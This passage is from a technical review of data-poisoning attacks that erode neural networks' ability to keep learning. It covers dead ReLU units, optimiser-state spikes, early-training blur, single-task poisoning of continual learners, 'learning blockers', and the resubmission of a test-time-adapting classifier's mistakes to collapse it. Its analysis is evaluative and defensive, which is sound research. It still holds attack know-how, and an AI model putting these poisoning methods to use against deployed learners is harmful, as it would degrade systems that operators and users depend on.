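new bias = 0 − 0.1 × 51 = −5.1

Inputs cannot go below 0, so the unit's weighted sum can never again exceed −5.1. The unit outputs zero for every input it can receive, so its gradient is zero and no clean example will change it. This is the frozen unit in Joudaki and colleagues' theorem. Weight decay does not reactivate it, because shrinking three negative numbers leaves them negative.

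The attacker needed an extreme target because the inputs were bounded. Without that bound, the input (10, 10) has the same effect with an ordinary target of 0. The output is 10, so the error is 10, the gradient for each weight is 100, and one step takes the weights to −9.5 and the bias to −1.

Gradient clipping is the obvious defense. If the norm of the gradient exceeds a limit, the training program scales the whole gradient down to that limit. With a limit of 1, the three gradients of 51 in the first example become 0.577 each. The weights then become 0.442 and the bias −0.058, so the unit can still activate.

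Clipping protects the unit from a single extreme example, but an attacker can still kill it by sending the same example six times. Each repetition lowers the unit's sum on the input (1, 1) by 0.173, so the sum falls from 1 to −0.04 after the sixth, and the unit is then silent on every allowed input. Capping the target instead of clipping is no better, since a target of −1 kills the unit in two steps.

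Real networks are harder to damage this way than the toy unit. That unit has a fixed output weight and no neighbours, so the closest it can get to a negative target is zero, and dying minimises its error. In a full network, other weights can reduce much of the error. An example also has no effect on units that are inactive for it, and a very negative target pushes units with negative output weights up, not down. Killing some units may not matter much either, because Nakatsuka and Kubo's network kept its plasticity with most of one layer dead. In ordinary classification, the error at each output never exceeds 1, whatever the label, so extreme targets are mainly a danger where a network predicts unbounded numbers, as many reinforcement learning agents do when they estimate future reward.

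### A spike in the optimiser's memory

A single huge gradient can also slow learning without killing any unit. AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, divides each step by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far. Suppose a weight normally receives gradients of size 1, and the attacker causes one of size 1,000 at the start. After *n* ordinary gradients, the sum is about 1,000,000 + *n*, compared with *n* in an unattacked twin. The attacked learner's steps are therefore this fraction of the twin's:

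√(*n* ÷ (1,000,000 + *n*))

The fraction reaches one half when *n* is about 333,000. A later spike shrinks steps less because the sum is already large. A spike after a million ordinary gradients reduces steps to only 71% of normal.

The effect of a spike fades much faster in Adam, which keeps a decaying average of squared gradients instead of a sum. With the usual decay of 0.999, the spike raises that average from 1 to about 1,000, and its contribution then shrinks by 0.1% at each step. Adam's step size recovers to half its normal value after about 5,800 steps. After about 7,000, the spike contributes less to the average than ordinary gradients do.

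In both cases, the plasticity loss comes from the optimiser's state rather than the network itself. The weights may be fine, and clearing the optimiser's state immediately restores the normal step size. Clipping also works much better here than it did for the ReLU unit, because if the program clips before it updates the optimiser, a gradient of 1,000 enters the sum as a gradient of 1.

### Large targets without extreme rewards

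In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested how large targets affect a network's later learning. They trained convolutional networks to predict a random number for each of 10,000 small photographs, with a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32 added to every number. Then they trained each network on new random numbers, with either the same constant or none. The larger the first constant, the worse the network fitted the new numbers, even when these were centred on zero.

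The damage came from the targets' large average, not from large values in themselves. When Lyle and colleagues made the targets more spread out but kept their average at zero, later learning did not suffer in the same way. The damage also did not depend on a changing environment, since the first task stayed the same throughout.

This happened because the networks encoded the constant in their features, along a single direction that was nearly the same for every image, rather than in the bias of the output layer, where it would have been harmless. In networks without normalisation layers, the largest singular value of the feature matrix rose from the order of a thousand, for targets centred on 0, to a hundred million, for targets centred on 100, which made the differences between images tiny by comparison. The largest singular value stayed high even after the networks had trained on new targets.

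In reinforcement learning, an attacker could cause large targets without sending a single large reward. Many agents learn to predict the total reward still to come, with each later reward multiplied by another factor γ, called the discount factor. If every reward is 1, the total is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

Klein and colleagues note that clipping rewards limits how large they grow in the Atari game Seaquest, though it may discard useful information. Even with each reward capped at 1, however, the agent's value targets can approach 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, so an attacker could raise the average target by supplying a steady stream of ordinary rewards. This is an inference, but Lyle and colleagues did find plasticity loss in an agent with a high discount factor and rewards that never exceeded 1, even with layer normalisation.

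They also found a remedy that appeared to remove the problem in that agent. The network assigns probabilities to a grid of possible values instead of predicting a value directly, which turns the task into classification. An operator who makes this change before release blocks much of this route of attack, and an attacker who only supplies data cannot undo the change.

### Too much training on too little experience

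The most striking evidence that experience can leave lasting damage comes from Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, normally updating the agent once per simulation step. In a test they call heavy priming, they let the agent collect 100 transitions (records of a situation, an action and what followed), updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

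Poor data is unlikely to fully explain this, even though an agent that runs badly sees only bad running. In a further experiment, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that performed poorly because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a newly initialised agent with the same settings. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, which shows that the experience was good enough to learn from but the first agent's networks could no longer learn from it.

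In heavy priming, the experimenters changed the number of updates, which an operator controls, so it is not quite an attack through data. An attacker might get a similar effect through repetition. At one update per step, trapping the robot in the same 100 transitions for 100,000 steps would also produce 100,000 updates on those transitions. But it would leave 100,000 near-identical records in the replay buffer, whereas heavy priming leaves only 100. Nikishin and colleagues did not test this version, and an attacker would need to control nearly everything the agent observes to carry it out.

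The more often the operator reuses data, the fewer steps such an attack would take. At nine updates per step, 100,000 updates would take about 11,000 steps. Klein and colleagues argue that frequent reuse amplifies plasticity loss but is probably not its main cause, since agents that reuse data sparingly also lose plasticity. Reuse would also give the few conversations that train a personal agent even more influence.

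### Damage that depends on timing

Some experience is harmful only early in training. In animals, a critical period is a stretch of early life when poor sensory input causes permanent impairment. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They blurred every training image by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. After some number of epochs (passes through the training data), they switched to clean images and trained for another 160 epochs.

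If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained on the same number of clean images but no blurred ones. A 40-epoch spell of blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late in training.

Achille and colleagues found similar trends with a fixed step size, although the critical period lasted longer, so the effect doesn't arise only because the step size had shrunk by the time the network saw clean images. They also found a critical period with the Adam optimiser and in two other kinds of network.

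Blurring the images did more lasting damage than replacing them with random noise, even though noise is the most drastic corruption. Networks recovered quickly from images turned upside down or labels consistently swapped. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns from blurred images that fine detail does not exist, but learns nothing about real images from noise. In networks trained on blurred images for too long, the middle layers, which normally handle small-scale detail, stayed underdeveloped after the blur was removed. A filter that rejects only obviously meaningless data would therefore miss the more damaging blurred images.

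An attacker might need to corrupt only one of several sensors. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) trained networks with two image inputs and blurred one of them at the start of training. The networks still made little use of that input after 180 more epochs without blur, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

These experiments measure a network's final performance on one task, not whether it can learn a new task as well as a fresh network can. They are also somewhat reassuring about deployed agents, because most went through early training under the developer's control. Systems that start learning almost from scratch after deployment would be exposed. A new user's adapter might also have a vulnerable early period, but experiments on whole image classifiers cannot show whether it does.

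### Abrupt change, and how much of it an attacker needs

Most demonstrations of plasticity loss switch tasks abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* tested how much this matters. A small network was trained to memorise random labels for 5,120 handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. With abrupt switches, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. Spreading each switch over 50 small steps kept accuracy almost perfect, apart from a minor decline after task 35. Smaller steps preserved more plasticity and left fewer dormant units.

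The same work proves a theorem that explains why. Training is like rolling downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. If the network sits at the bottom of a smooth bowl and each change moves the bowl only slightly, the network stays inside it and rolls to the new lowest point. A sudden change can leave the network outside the bowl, and it may then roll into a worse one. The theorem assumes that each change only slightly stretches or rotates the landscape. Changes in real data may not meet this assumption, especially when an attacker chooses them.

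An experiment by Lyle and colleagues gives an idea of how abrupt the change has to be. They repeatedly gave new random labels to a fraction of a set of photographs, relabelling smaller fractions more often so that the total amount of relabelling stayed the same. Relabelling 1% at a time did very little harm, but relabelling 10% at a time made learning decline quickly.

In their networks, preactivations fell after a switch. This fall and Adam's oversized steps together silenced some units on all the data within a few updates, though some of those units later recovered. Clearing Adam's state before the switch roughly halved the number of dead units.

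However, the shift in preactivations may not be enough by itself to cause plasticity loss. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) proposed a variant of dropout that preserves plasticity, and found a large shift in networks trained with it too. That shift stayed bounded, whereas with ordinary dropout it kept growing as learning got worse.

These results suggest that an attacker could cause plasticity loss through abrupt changes to the data, but that it would take many of them. One switch does not seem to be enough, given the quick recovery from swapped labels in Achille and colleagues' experiment. The collapse to guessing took up to 50 complete relabellings, with 240 passes through the data for each, or about 120,000 updates in all. The experimenters controlled every label throughout. An outsider who supplies a small share of a shared system's data cannot cause switches of that size.

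Operators can also make an abrupt change gradual again. One method in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* trains on a mixture of old and new examples and slowly raises the share of new ones. It preserved plasticity in a small language model as well. A replay buffer with plenty of old data has a similar effect, though that isn't its main purpose. The most exposed learner would therefore be one that trains only on its latest data and gets all of it from one source. But gradual change does not guarantee safety, since three of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' language models declined even though their data mixture stayed constant.

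It is also unclear whether an attacker would do more damage by changing labels or inputs. According to Klein and colleagues, some researchers trace dormant units mainly to changing targets, while others argue that a network can handle new labels by adjusting its output layer alone and has to rebuild its features only when the inputs change. In the experiments on gradual change, new labels did far more damage. Scrambling the pixels of each image lowered an unprotected network's score by only about ten points over 100 tasks. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing labels, because random labels have to be memorised one by one, while scrambled images still have patterns to learn.

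### An attack aimed at dead units

Until recently, the evidence that attackers could target the internal mechanisms of plasticity came from experiments like these. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced attacks that choose training data meant to silence ReLU units. An earlier attack had the same aim but rearranged a network's initial weights, which requires access to the network. The new attacks work only through the data, although the attacker must know the model, the loss function and the training set.

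The mildest attack only reorders the training examples. It repeatedly searches a pool of 5,000 handwritten digits for the one that, once trained on, leaves the weights in a chosen layer with the lowest sum, which should make preactivations more negative. Putting 100 digits chosen this way before the other 59,900 reduced accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%.

The stronger attacks add fake images to the training data. The attacker constructs a damaged copy of the network, by reordering data or rearranging weights, then generates images whose gradients resemble those the damaged copy produces. The victim is a separate, newly initialised network that shuffles its data, so the attacker controls neither its weights nor the order of examples. Adding 200 of these images (0.33% of the data), all labelled as the same digit, left accuracy after five epochs at 86% to 88% in most cases, compared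 with about 96% without them.

That is a large effect for so little poison, but it may not be plasticity loss. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and did not count dead units, so they did not establish that the attack works the way they intended. The numbers also closely fit another explanation, that the network stopped recognising one digit and was otherwise unharmed. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so this would lower accuracy from 96% to roughly 86%. When Li and colleagues added 2,000 fake images spread over all ten labels, the network recovered to about its normal accuracy by the end of training. That would be surprising if the images destroyed units regardless of label, but less surprising if the damage came from favouring one label. Accuracy for each digit would help decide between the two explanations, but they report only the overall figure.

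The results also do not show that the damage lasts. Each condition had a single run, training stopped after five epochs, and in some conditions accuracy was already returning to normal by then. Li and colleagues say that a deficit after five epochs does not establish that the network cannot recover. The poison stayed in the training data throughout, so the network never had a chance to recover on clean data.

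Kluss and Bunzel's attacks also aim to block future learning, but the two researchers judge them by accuracy on later tasks, not by dead units or feature rank. It is unclear whether anyone has published an attack that chooses data to lower feature rank or to destroy a reinforcement learning agent's plasticity. A convincing test of such an attack would count dead units or measure feature rank before and after, then remove the poisoned data and check for remaining damage on a new task.

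## Can poisoning one task stop a classifier from learning later ones?

An attacker who poisons a single task can make an image classifier much less accurate on tasks it learns afterwards. Two teams measured this effect, and their largest losses were 13.7 points and 62%. However, neither team checked whether a new network would have learned the later tasks better, and most of the large losses could have happened without damage to the network's ability to learn.

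### Attacks that make classifiers forget

Earlier attacks on continual learners mostly aimed to destroy what a network already knew. A common target was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a training method that protects old skills by penalising changes to the weights they depend on. On each new task, EWC minimises

loss on the new task + λ × sum over all weights of [importance × (new value − old value)²]

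A weight's importance is the square of its gradient at the end of the previous task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, put a small grey square and a false label on 1% of the training images in every task after the first. Accuracy on the first task then fell from 98% to 69% when half of its test images carried the square, but stayed at 98% when none did. Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, slightly altered images from later tasks without using such a trigger or false labels. Training on the altered images had nearly the same effect as training on mislabelled images from the first task. When they altered a fifth of the later data, EWC's accuracy on the first task fell from 67% to 51%. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues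 (2023), in *BrainWash*, assumed an attacker who has the model's weights but no old data. The attacker uses the weights to reconstruct approximate copies of the old images, then adds noise to the newest task's images so that training on them raises the model's error on those copies. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised the average loss of accuracy on old tasks under EWC from 5.2 to 29.1 points.

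*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes an attack that takes effect only after the poisoned task is over. It targets a system that keeps no old images, but trains a second model to generate imitations of them and mixes these into the classifier's later training. The attacker mislabels a quarter of the images in each task and adds a faint trigger to each one, which differs from image to image. At first, the classifier associates the wrong labels with the triggers and still does well on clean images. But the second model reproduces the wrong labels without the triggers, so the classifier later trains on mislabelled images that have no trigger. On handwritten digits, its accuracy on past tasks fell to about 25%.

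These attacks can make a classifier forget earlier tasks without stopping it from learning new ones. Kang and colleagues' classifier still reached nearly 100% accuracy on each new pair of digits, and Li and Ditzler's EWC network did about as well on its final task with or without the poison.

### One blurred task

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues studied how poisoning one task affects later tasks in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. Their attacker is one of several data suppliers and controls the data for one task, but cannot access the model and knows nothing about the other tasks. The attacker leaves the labels correct and only applies an ordinary image corruption, which was blur in the main experiments.

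In the simpler attack, the attacker blurs every image in the task. In the other, called bait, they blur every image in only half of the classes. Suppose the task is to tell deer from dogs, and the attacker blurs only the deer. The network can succeed in training by learning that blurry means deer, but this rule fails on a sharp photograph of a deer.

The experimenters split CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third. They split CIFAR-100 into a first task of 50 classes and five more tasks of ten classes each, and poisoned the fourth. In both cases, two clean tasks followed the poisoned one. At test time, the network had to choose among all the classes it had been trained on so far, without being told which task an image came from.

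The main attacked classifier used learning without forgetting (LwF). LwF saves a copy of the network before each new task, then penalises the network during training if its outputs for the old classes, on the new images, differ from the copy's. The experiments also tested EWC, joint training (training on all the data so far at once), and plain training with 2,000 stored examples from earlier tasks. The table gives average accuracy on the tasks after the poisoned one, measured at the end of the sequence.

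| Learner and data | No poison | All classes blurred | Half the classes blurred (bait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 65.4% | 50.2% |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | 69.7% | 68.6% | 62.3% |
| LwF, Tiny ImageNet | 65.9% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| EWC, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 29.5% | 24.9% |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Joint training, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Joint training, CIFAR-100 | 66.5% | 67.1% | 66.6% |
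| Stored examples, CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stored examples, CIFAR-100 | 64.3% | 64.7% | 64.2% |

Bait lowered LwF's scores on later tasks by 13.7 points in CIFAR-10 and 7.4 in CIFAR-100. A closely related method that also tries to preserve what the network attends to lost 12.6 and 8.0 points. On both datasets, blurring half the classes harmed later tasks more than blurring all of them, even though it corrupts half as many images. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the false shortcut interferes with later learning more than a uniform change in the images does. But blurring all the classes did more harm on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, so this may not hold in general.

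The poison hardly reduced accuracy on later tasks under EWC. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of resistance, because even the unpoisoned EWC network averaged only 18% accuracy over all ten classes, when guessing would give 10%. The CIFAR-100 result is more informative, because that network learned later tasks reasonably well with or without the poison. In joint training, the poison reduced accuracy only on the poisoned classes.

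Bait did even more harm to older tasks. LwF's final accuracy on the tasks before the poisoned one fell by 18.5 points in CIFAR-10.

### How much of the task the attacker needs

The attacker has to corrupt nearly every image in the targeted classes. Blurring 80% of the images in half the classes did much less damage than blurring every image in those classes, and at lower percentages even the strongest blur had a negligible effect. This makes sense if the damage comes from the classifier learning a shortcut, such as "blurry means deer", because any sharp images of deer left in the data contradict it. Using five kinds of corruption, each on different classes, also weakened the attack. It lowered LwF's accuracy on later CIFAR-100 tasks by 4.4 points, compared with 7.4 for blur alone.

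A supplier who delivers a whole batch of training data could meet this requirement, but an ordinary user of a shared service could not unless the operator trains on each user's data separately.

The operator might not notice the attack while the network is learning the poisoned task. Operators usually check the network's accuracy on images set aside from each new batch, but here those images contain the same blur, so the shortcut works on them too. On CIFAR-10, the LwF network's accuracy on clean images from the poisoned task was 21.4 points below normal right after training. An operator would need clean images from another source to detect this drop.

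Poison in the first task did the most harm to later learning. This fits the experiments by Achille and colleagues, in which blur early in training left lasting deficits. But Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that the first task is also the easiest to protect, because the operator has much more control over it than over later data.

Stored examples almost completely stopped the attack, and accuracy on later tasks changed by at most half a point (last two rows of the table). Because the attacker could poison only one task, every stored example was guaranteed to be clean while the network learned that task. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic. An attacker who supplied two batches could get poisoned images into the store with the first and attack with the second.

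### Lower accuracy without lost plasticity

A network can learn a new task and still score badly on it. The network in these experiments chooses among all old and new classes, so mistaking new examples for old classes also lowers its accuracy on the new task. Suppose the new task is to tell frogs from horses, and the network does this perfectly when those are the only options, but labels a fifth of the frogs as dogs, an old class, when it can choose any class. Its accuracy on frogs is then 80%, even though it has learned to tell them from horses.

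Something like this happened after the bait attack. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the network almost never predicted the class that had been blurred, and predicted the sharp class paired with it far too often. All the test images were sharp, so the shortcut from the poisoned task would favour the sharp class. But the network had not collapsed as a whole. A two-dimensional map of its outputs still showed separate groups, and Pawlak and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that everything had shrunk to a single representation.

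LwF may also have preserved the mistake. After the poisoned task, the saved copy of the network is poisoned too. If that copy tends to classify sharp images as dogs, LwF's penalty pushes the network to keep doing so while it learns frogs and horses. This would explain why LwF and its close relative lost accuracy on later tasks while EWC and joint training did not. Pawlak and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is an inference from how the methods work.

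One of their results complicates this explanation. When they made LwF's penalty ten times stronger, the loss on later tasks in CIFAR-100 shrank from 12.6 points to 7.4, though it should have grown if the penalty preserves the mistake. The loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 points to 7.1. The stronger penalty may also limit how much the network learns from the poisoned task. Pawlak and colleagues favour this reading, and point out that a network whose weights never change cannot be poisoned.

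Scoring each later image with the choice restricted to the classes in its own task would help show whether the network learned that task. If most of the missing accuracy returns, the network learned the task but confuses it with older ones. It would also help to compare the attacked network on the later tasks, under the same restriction, with an otherwise identical unattacked network and a new network. Pawlak and colleagues did not compare it with a new network, and they did not measure dormant units or feature rank.

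### Learning blockers

Kluss and Bunzel designed attacks to stop a network from learning a chosen future task, and they call the poisoned data "learning blockers". Pawlak and colleagues had already measured the effect of poison on later tasks. Both groups claimed to be first, with Kluss and Bunzel writing that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied attacks on plasticity before.

Kluss and Bunzel treated each of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a separate task, so the network learned one class at a time. They made 4,480 runs, half of them without an attack for comparison. The MNIST runs used iCaRL, which stores examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples have the most similar features on average. The CIFAR-10 runs used iCaRL, ER-ACE and DER. ER-ACE replays stored examples but computes the loss on them separately from the loss on new data. DER,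 as they describe it, adds a new feature extractor for every task and freezes the old ones.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | An earlier class gets the target's label | Down by up to 62% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10 |
| Full tensor exchange | The target's images replace those of an earlier class | Down by up to 60% on MNIST, mixed on CIFAR-10 |
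| Attraction, coincident | The target's own images, moved towards an earlier label | Near zero on CIFAR-10 |
| Repulsion, coincident | The target's own images, moved away from an earlier label | Near zero on CIFAR-10, with one exception |
| Attraction, preceding | Images in the task just before, moved towards the target's label | Little change or mixed on CIFAR-10 |
| Repulsion, preceding | Images in the task just before, moved away from the target's label | Down by up to 10% on CIFAR-10, but sometimes up |

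### Contradictory labels

In the label exchange attack, the network first learns to label handwritten twos as "nine". When the real nines arrive, it has to give two different digits the same label. Kluss and Bunzel interpret the resulting drop in accuracy as a loss of plasticity, but a network can learn the nines well and still misclassify them.

An invented example shows how this could happen with iCaRL. Suppose the network reduces each image to one number, and that twos average 0, nines average 10 and fours average 12. If half of the stored examples labelled "nine" are really twos, the average for that label is 5. A typical nine, at 10, is then 5 away from the average for "nine" but only 2 away from the average for "four", so iCaRL classifies it as a four. The network still separates the three digits and the fault is in the stored labels, so deleting the mislabelled examples would correct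 it without further training.

The results for DER are also evidence against lost plasticity. Label exchange reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 40%, the most notable drop among the three learners. If DER starts each new feature extractor from random weights, poison in an earlier task cannot have disabled the units that learn the new one. Conflicting labels could still cause errors in the final layer, which combines the extractors' outputs.

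Full tensor exchange creates a similar contradiction, because the network sees the target's images first under a wrong label and then under the right one. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on the target only in some cases for ER-ACE and iCaRL, and not for DER. It increased forgetting in all three, by up to about 25%.

### Clean data after subtle poison

The other four attacks change images only slightly. The attacker copies the model, computes how each pixel affects the loss for a chosen label, and uses the result to adjust the image a little, up to 40 times. A limit on the total change makes it hard for a person to see.

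In the coincident versions, the attacker alters the target's own training images. A network trained on distorted pictures of ships may well fail on normal ones even if it is still good at learning, so near-zero accuracy on clean test images does not show that it has lost plasticity.

Still, the near-zero result is surprising, because the attacks left more than half of the target's 5,000 images unchanged on average. Kluss and Bunzel suggest that learning the altered images requires large changes to the weights, which the learner's protections against forgetting limit. They did not test this by training a new network, which has nothing to protect, on the same mixture of images. If their explanation is right, that network should learn the class. If it also failed, the cause would be the training data.

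The preceding versions are the best test of whether poison can block later learning, because the target's images and labels are both clean. The attacker is also very strong, since they know the model and the training method and already have the data for the target task. They can therefore train a copy of the model on both tasks and see in advance how it will learn the target.

Even so, the effects on the target were small and inconsistent, and no attack reduced accuracy by more than about 10%. Kluss and Bunzel tested eight targets for each learner. With attraction, DER was as accurate as in the unattacked runs, ER-ACE did slightly worse on five targets but over 20% better on another, and iCaRL improved on five of the eight. With repulsion, DER did worse on four targets and much better on one, while ER-ACE and iCaRL mostly matched the unattacked runs apart from a few outliers, most of which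 were improvements.

The repulsion attack did much more harm to the task that contained the poison, where accuracy fell by up to 70%. Kluss and Bunzel nevertheless count it as a successful attack on plasticity. Because the increases were larger than the decreases, the results do not show that an attacker can reliably make a clean task harder to learn. They also do not show that the network lost a general ability to learn, because Kluss and Bunzel did not compare any attacked network with a new one.

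### After the poison stops

In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, two clean tasks follow the poisoned one, which gives the network a short period to recover. At the end of the CIFAR-10 sequence, the LwF network attacked with bait averaged 46.0% accuracy over all ten classes, compared with 60.5% for the unattacked network. The attacked network was still 14.5 points behind after 400 passes through clean data, 200 for each clean task.

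The attacked network did not recover on the poisoned task, although the gap between the two networks narrowed from 21.4 points to 8.3. The gap narrowed because the unattacked network forgot more. Its accuracy on that task fell from 67.2% to 50.2%, while the attacked network's fell from 45.8% to 41.9%. Later training did not include those classes, so neither network had much chance to relearn them.

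The published averages for later tasks combine the two tasks that followed the poisoned one, so they don't show whether the second suffered less than the first, which would mean the damage was fading. A longer sequence of tasks would help settle this, as would clean images from the poisoned classes. Pawlak and colleagues instead propose detecting a poisoned task and restoring the weights saved before it, which doesn't test whether more learning would repair the damage.

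Kluss and Bunzel's experiments provide less evidence about recovery. On CIFAR-10 they measured accuracy on the target right after the network had learned it, and they leave to future work whether known methods of removing unwanted training data could undo the attacks. An easy first test would be to retrain the attacked network on the target class with clean images and correct labels, and compare its progress with that of an otherwise identical network that was not attacked. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. The attacks on ReLU units in *Let the Neurons Die* do not show whether a network can recover on later tasks, because the network in those experiments trained on only one.

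Both teams also studied an attacker who poisons just one task. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed number of tasks, however long the sequence, from those who poison a constant share of them. One of its defences guarantees convergence if the share of attacked tasks shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows. That guarantee would not cover a supplier who delivers a bad batch every month, and neither team's experiments show whether the damage from repeated batches would accumulate.

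## Can a stream of unlabelled inputs collapse a model that adapts as it is used?

Attackers can make some image classifiers much less accurate by sending them unlabelled images. Some adapting classifiers stop predicting whole classes even when nobody attacks them. There is much less evidence that the damage from an attack lasts. When one team fed clean images to the models it had attacked, their accuracy recovered.

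Test-time adaptation means updating a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, which helps it cope with changed conditions. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes in fog, and usually nobody is available to label foggy photographs for it. Anyone who can submit an image can influence the model's updates, whereas the poisoners in the previous section supplied labelled training data.

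### Training on its own predictions

A classifier gives each class a probability. The simplest adaptation methods change the model so that these probabilities become more decisive, by minimising their entropy:

entropy = −(*q*₁ log *q*₁ + *q*₂ log *q*₂ + … + *q*_K log *q*_K)

Here *q*₁ is the probability of the first class, and so on up to class *K*. With two classes, the entropy is 0.61 when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, falls to 0.33 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and reaches 0 when the model is certain. The formula does not include the right answer, so if a photograph shows a cat and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, minimising entropy pushes that probability towards 1. Other methods train on the predicted class as if it were the true label, which also reinforces mistakes.

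Many methods slow the process down by keeping two copies of the model. The student trains on the latest inputs, and the teacher holds a running average of the student's weights:

teacher's new weights = α × teacher's old weights + (1 − α) × student's weights

With α = 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step. If an attack held the student at one bad setting, the teacher would be 63% of the way there after 100 steps. With α = 0.999, it would be 10% of the way after 100 steps and 39% after 500. Averaging would slow the teacher's repair as much as it slows the damage.

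### Collapse without an attacker

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define collapse formally. A model has collapsed from step τ if there is some set of classes *S* for which

P(true class is in *S*) > 0, but P(predicted class is in *S*) → 0 as the step number approaches τ

In other words, those classes still occur but the model no longer predicts them. It may still do well on the rest.

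One test used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs degraded by noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The models went through all the corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. RoTTA, an adaptation method designed for such streams, had an error rate of 24.6% on the first pass and 70.3% on the last. Without adaptation, the same classifier had an error rate of 43.5%. By the end, RoTTA labelled almost every animal "deer" and vehicles "airplane". The error rate of CoTTA, an early method that uses a teacher model and a student model, rose from 82% to 89%. Random guessing would give 90%.

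Hoang and colleagues explain the process with a toy classifier that sorts numbers into two classes. Class 0 is a bell curve centred on 0 and class 1 a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equally common. The classifier stores an estimated mean and spread for each class and assigns each new number to the more likely one. Then it updates the mean of that class:

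new mean = (1 − *r*) × old mean + *r* × average of the numbers just assigned to the class

Suppose a tenth of the numbers assigned to class 0 really belong to class 1 and are typical of it. The average of all the numbers assigned to class 0 is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the estimated mean of class 0 drifts from 0 towards 0.2. The boundary between the classes shifts with it, and more of class 1 is labelled 0. This raises the share of errors among the numbers assigned to class 0, and the mean drifts further. If that share reaches one half, the classifier labels everything 0, and the estimated mean of class 0 settles at 1, the centre of all the data.

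A theorem describes the drift. Let *D* be the distance between the true means, *d* the distance from class 0's estimated mean to class 1's true mean, ε the share of errors among numbers labelled 0, and *p*₀ the frequency of class 0. Then, on average,

change in *d* ≤ *r* × *p*₀ × (*D* − *d* ÷ (1 − ε))

At the start *d* equals *D*, so any error rate above zero makes the right-hand side negative, and class 0's mean has to move towards class 1. Once *d* has fallen to (1 − ε) × *D*, the bound no longer implies further movement. With ε fixed at 0.1, this happens at *d* = 1.8, which corresponds to the mean of 0.2 in the example. A constant error rate therefore causes a limited shift, and the model collapses only if the error rate keeps rising.

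In a simulation, flipping a tenth of the correct class 1 labels at every step merged the two classes. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate. The theorem assumes that the errors occur, whatever their source, so an attacker would need a way to keep producing them.

### Resubmitting the model's mistakes

In *R.I.P*, the same three researchers, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), describe one such attack, called Reusing of Incorrect Predictions. The attacker chooses a victim class, submits images of it, then resubmits the ones the model misclassifies in later batches. The attacker needs to know the true labels and see the model's predictions, but does not alter the images.

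Their version of the toy classifier has one class centred on −1 and the victim class centred on 2. With equal spreads, the boundary is at 0.5, and 6.7% of the victim class falls below it. The attacker sends only numbers from that 6.7%. The classifier assigns them to the other class, whose estimated mean rises. If it rises from −1 to −0.8, the boundary moves to 0.6, and 8.1% of the victim class falls below it. The attacker can then send numbers from further inside the victim class, which moves the boundary again.

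Many adaptation methods also use augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped, rotated or recoloured copies of each image. The toy classifier imitates this by adding random noise to each number. Some copies of a misclassified number land beyond the boundary, and the wrong class expands to cover them. Over 120 steps, the toy classifier collapsed completely only when the attacker resubmitted errors and the classifier used augmentation. Without augmentation, the boundary moved but both classes remained.

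In tests on real images, the attack ran for 500 steps with batches of 64 images. The table gives error rates averaged over all classes, all 500 steps and ten choices of victim class, so it compares attacked runs with unattacked ones but doesn't show how error changed during an attack. PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues had designed to prevent collapse, updates the model less the further it drifts from its original state. ROID blends some of the original weights back in at each step, and EATA skips inputs on which the model is unsure.

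| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9% | 72.9% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
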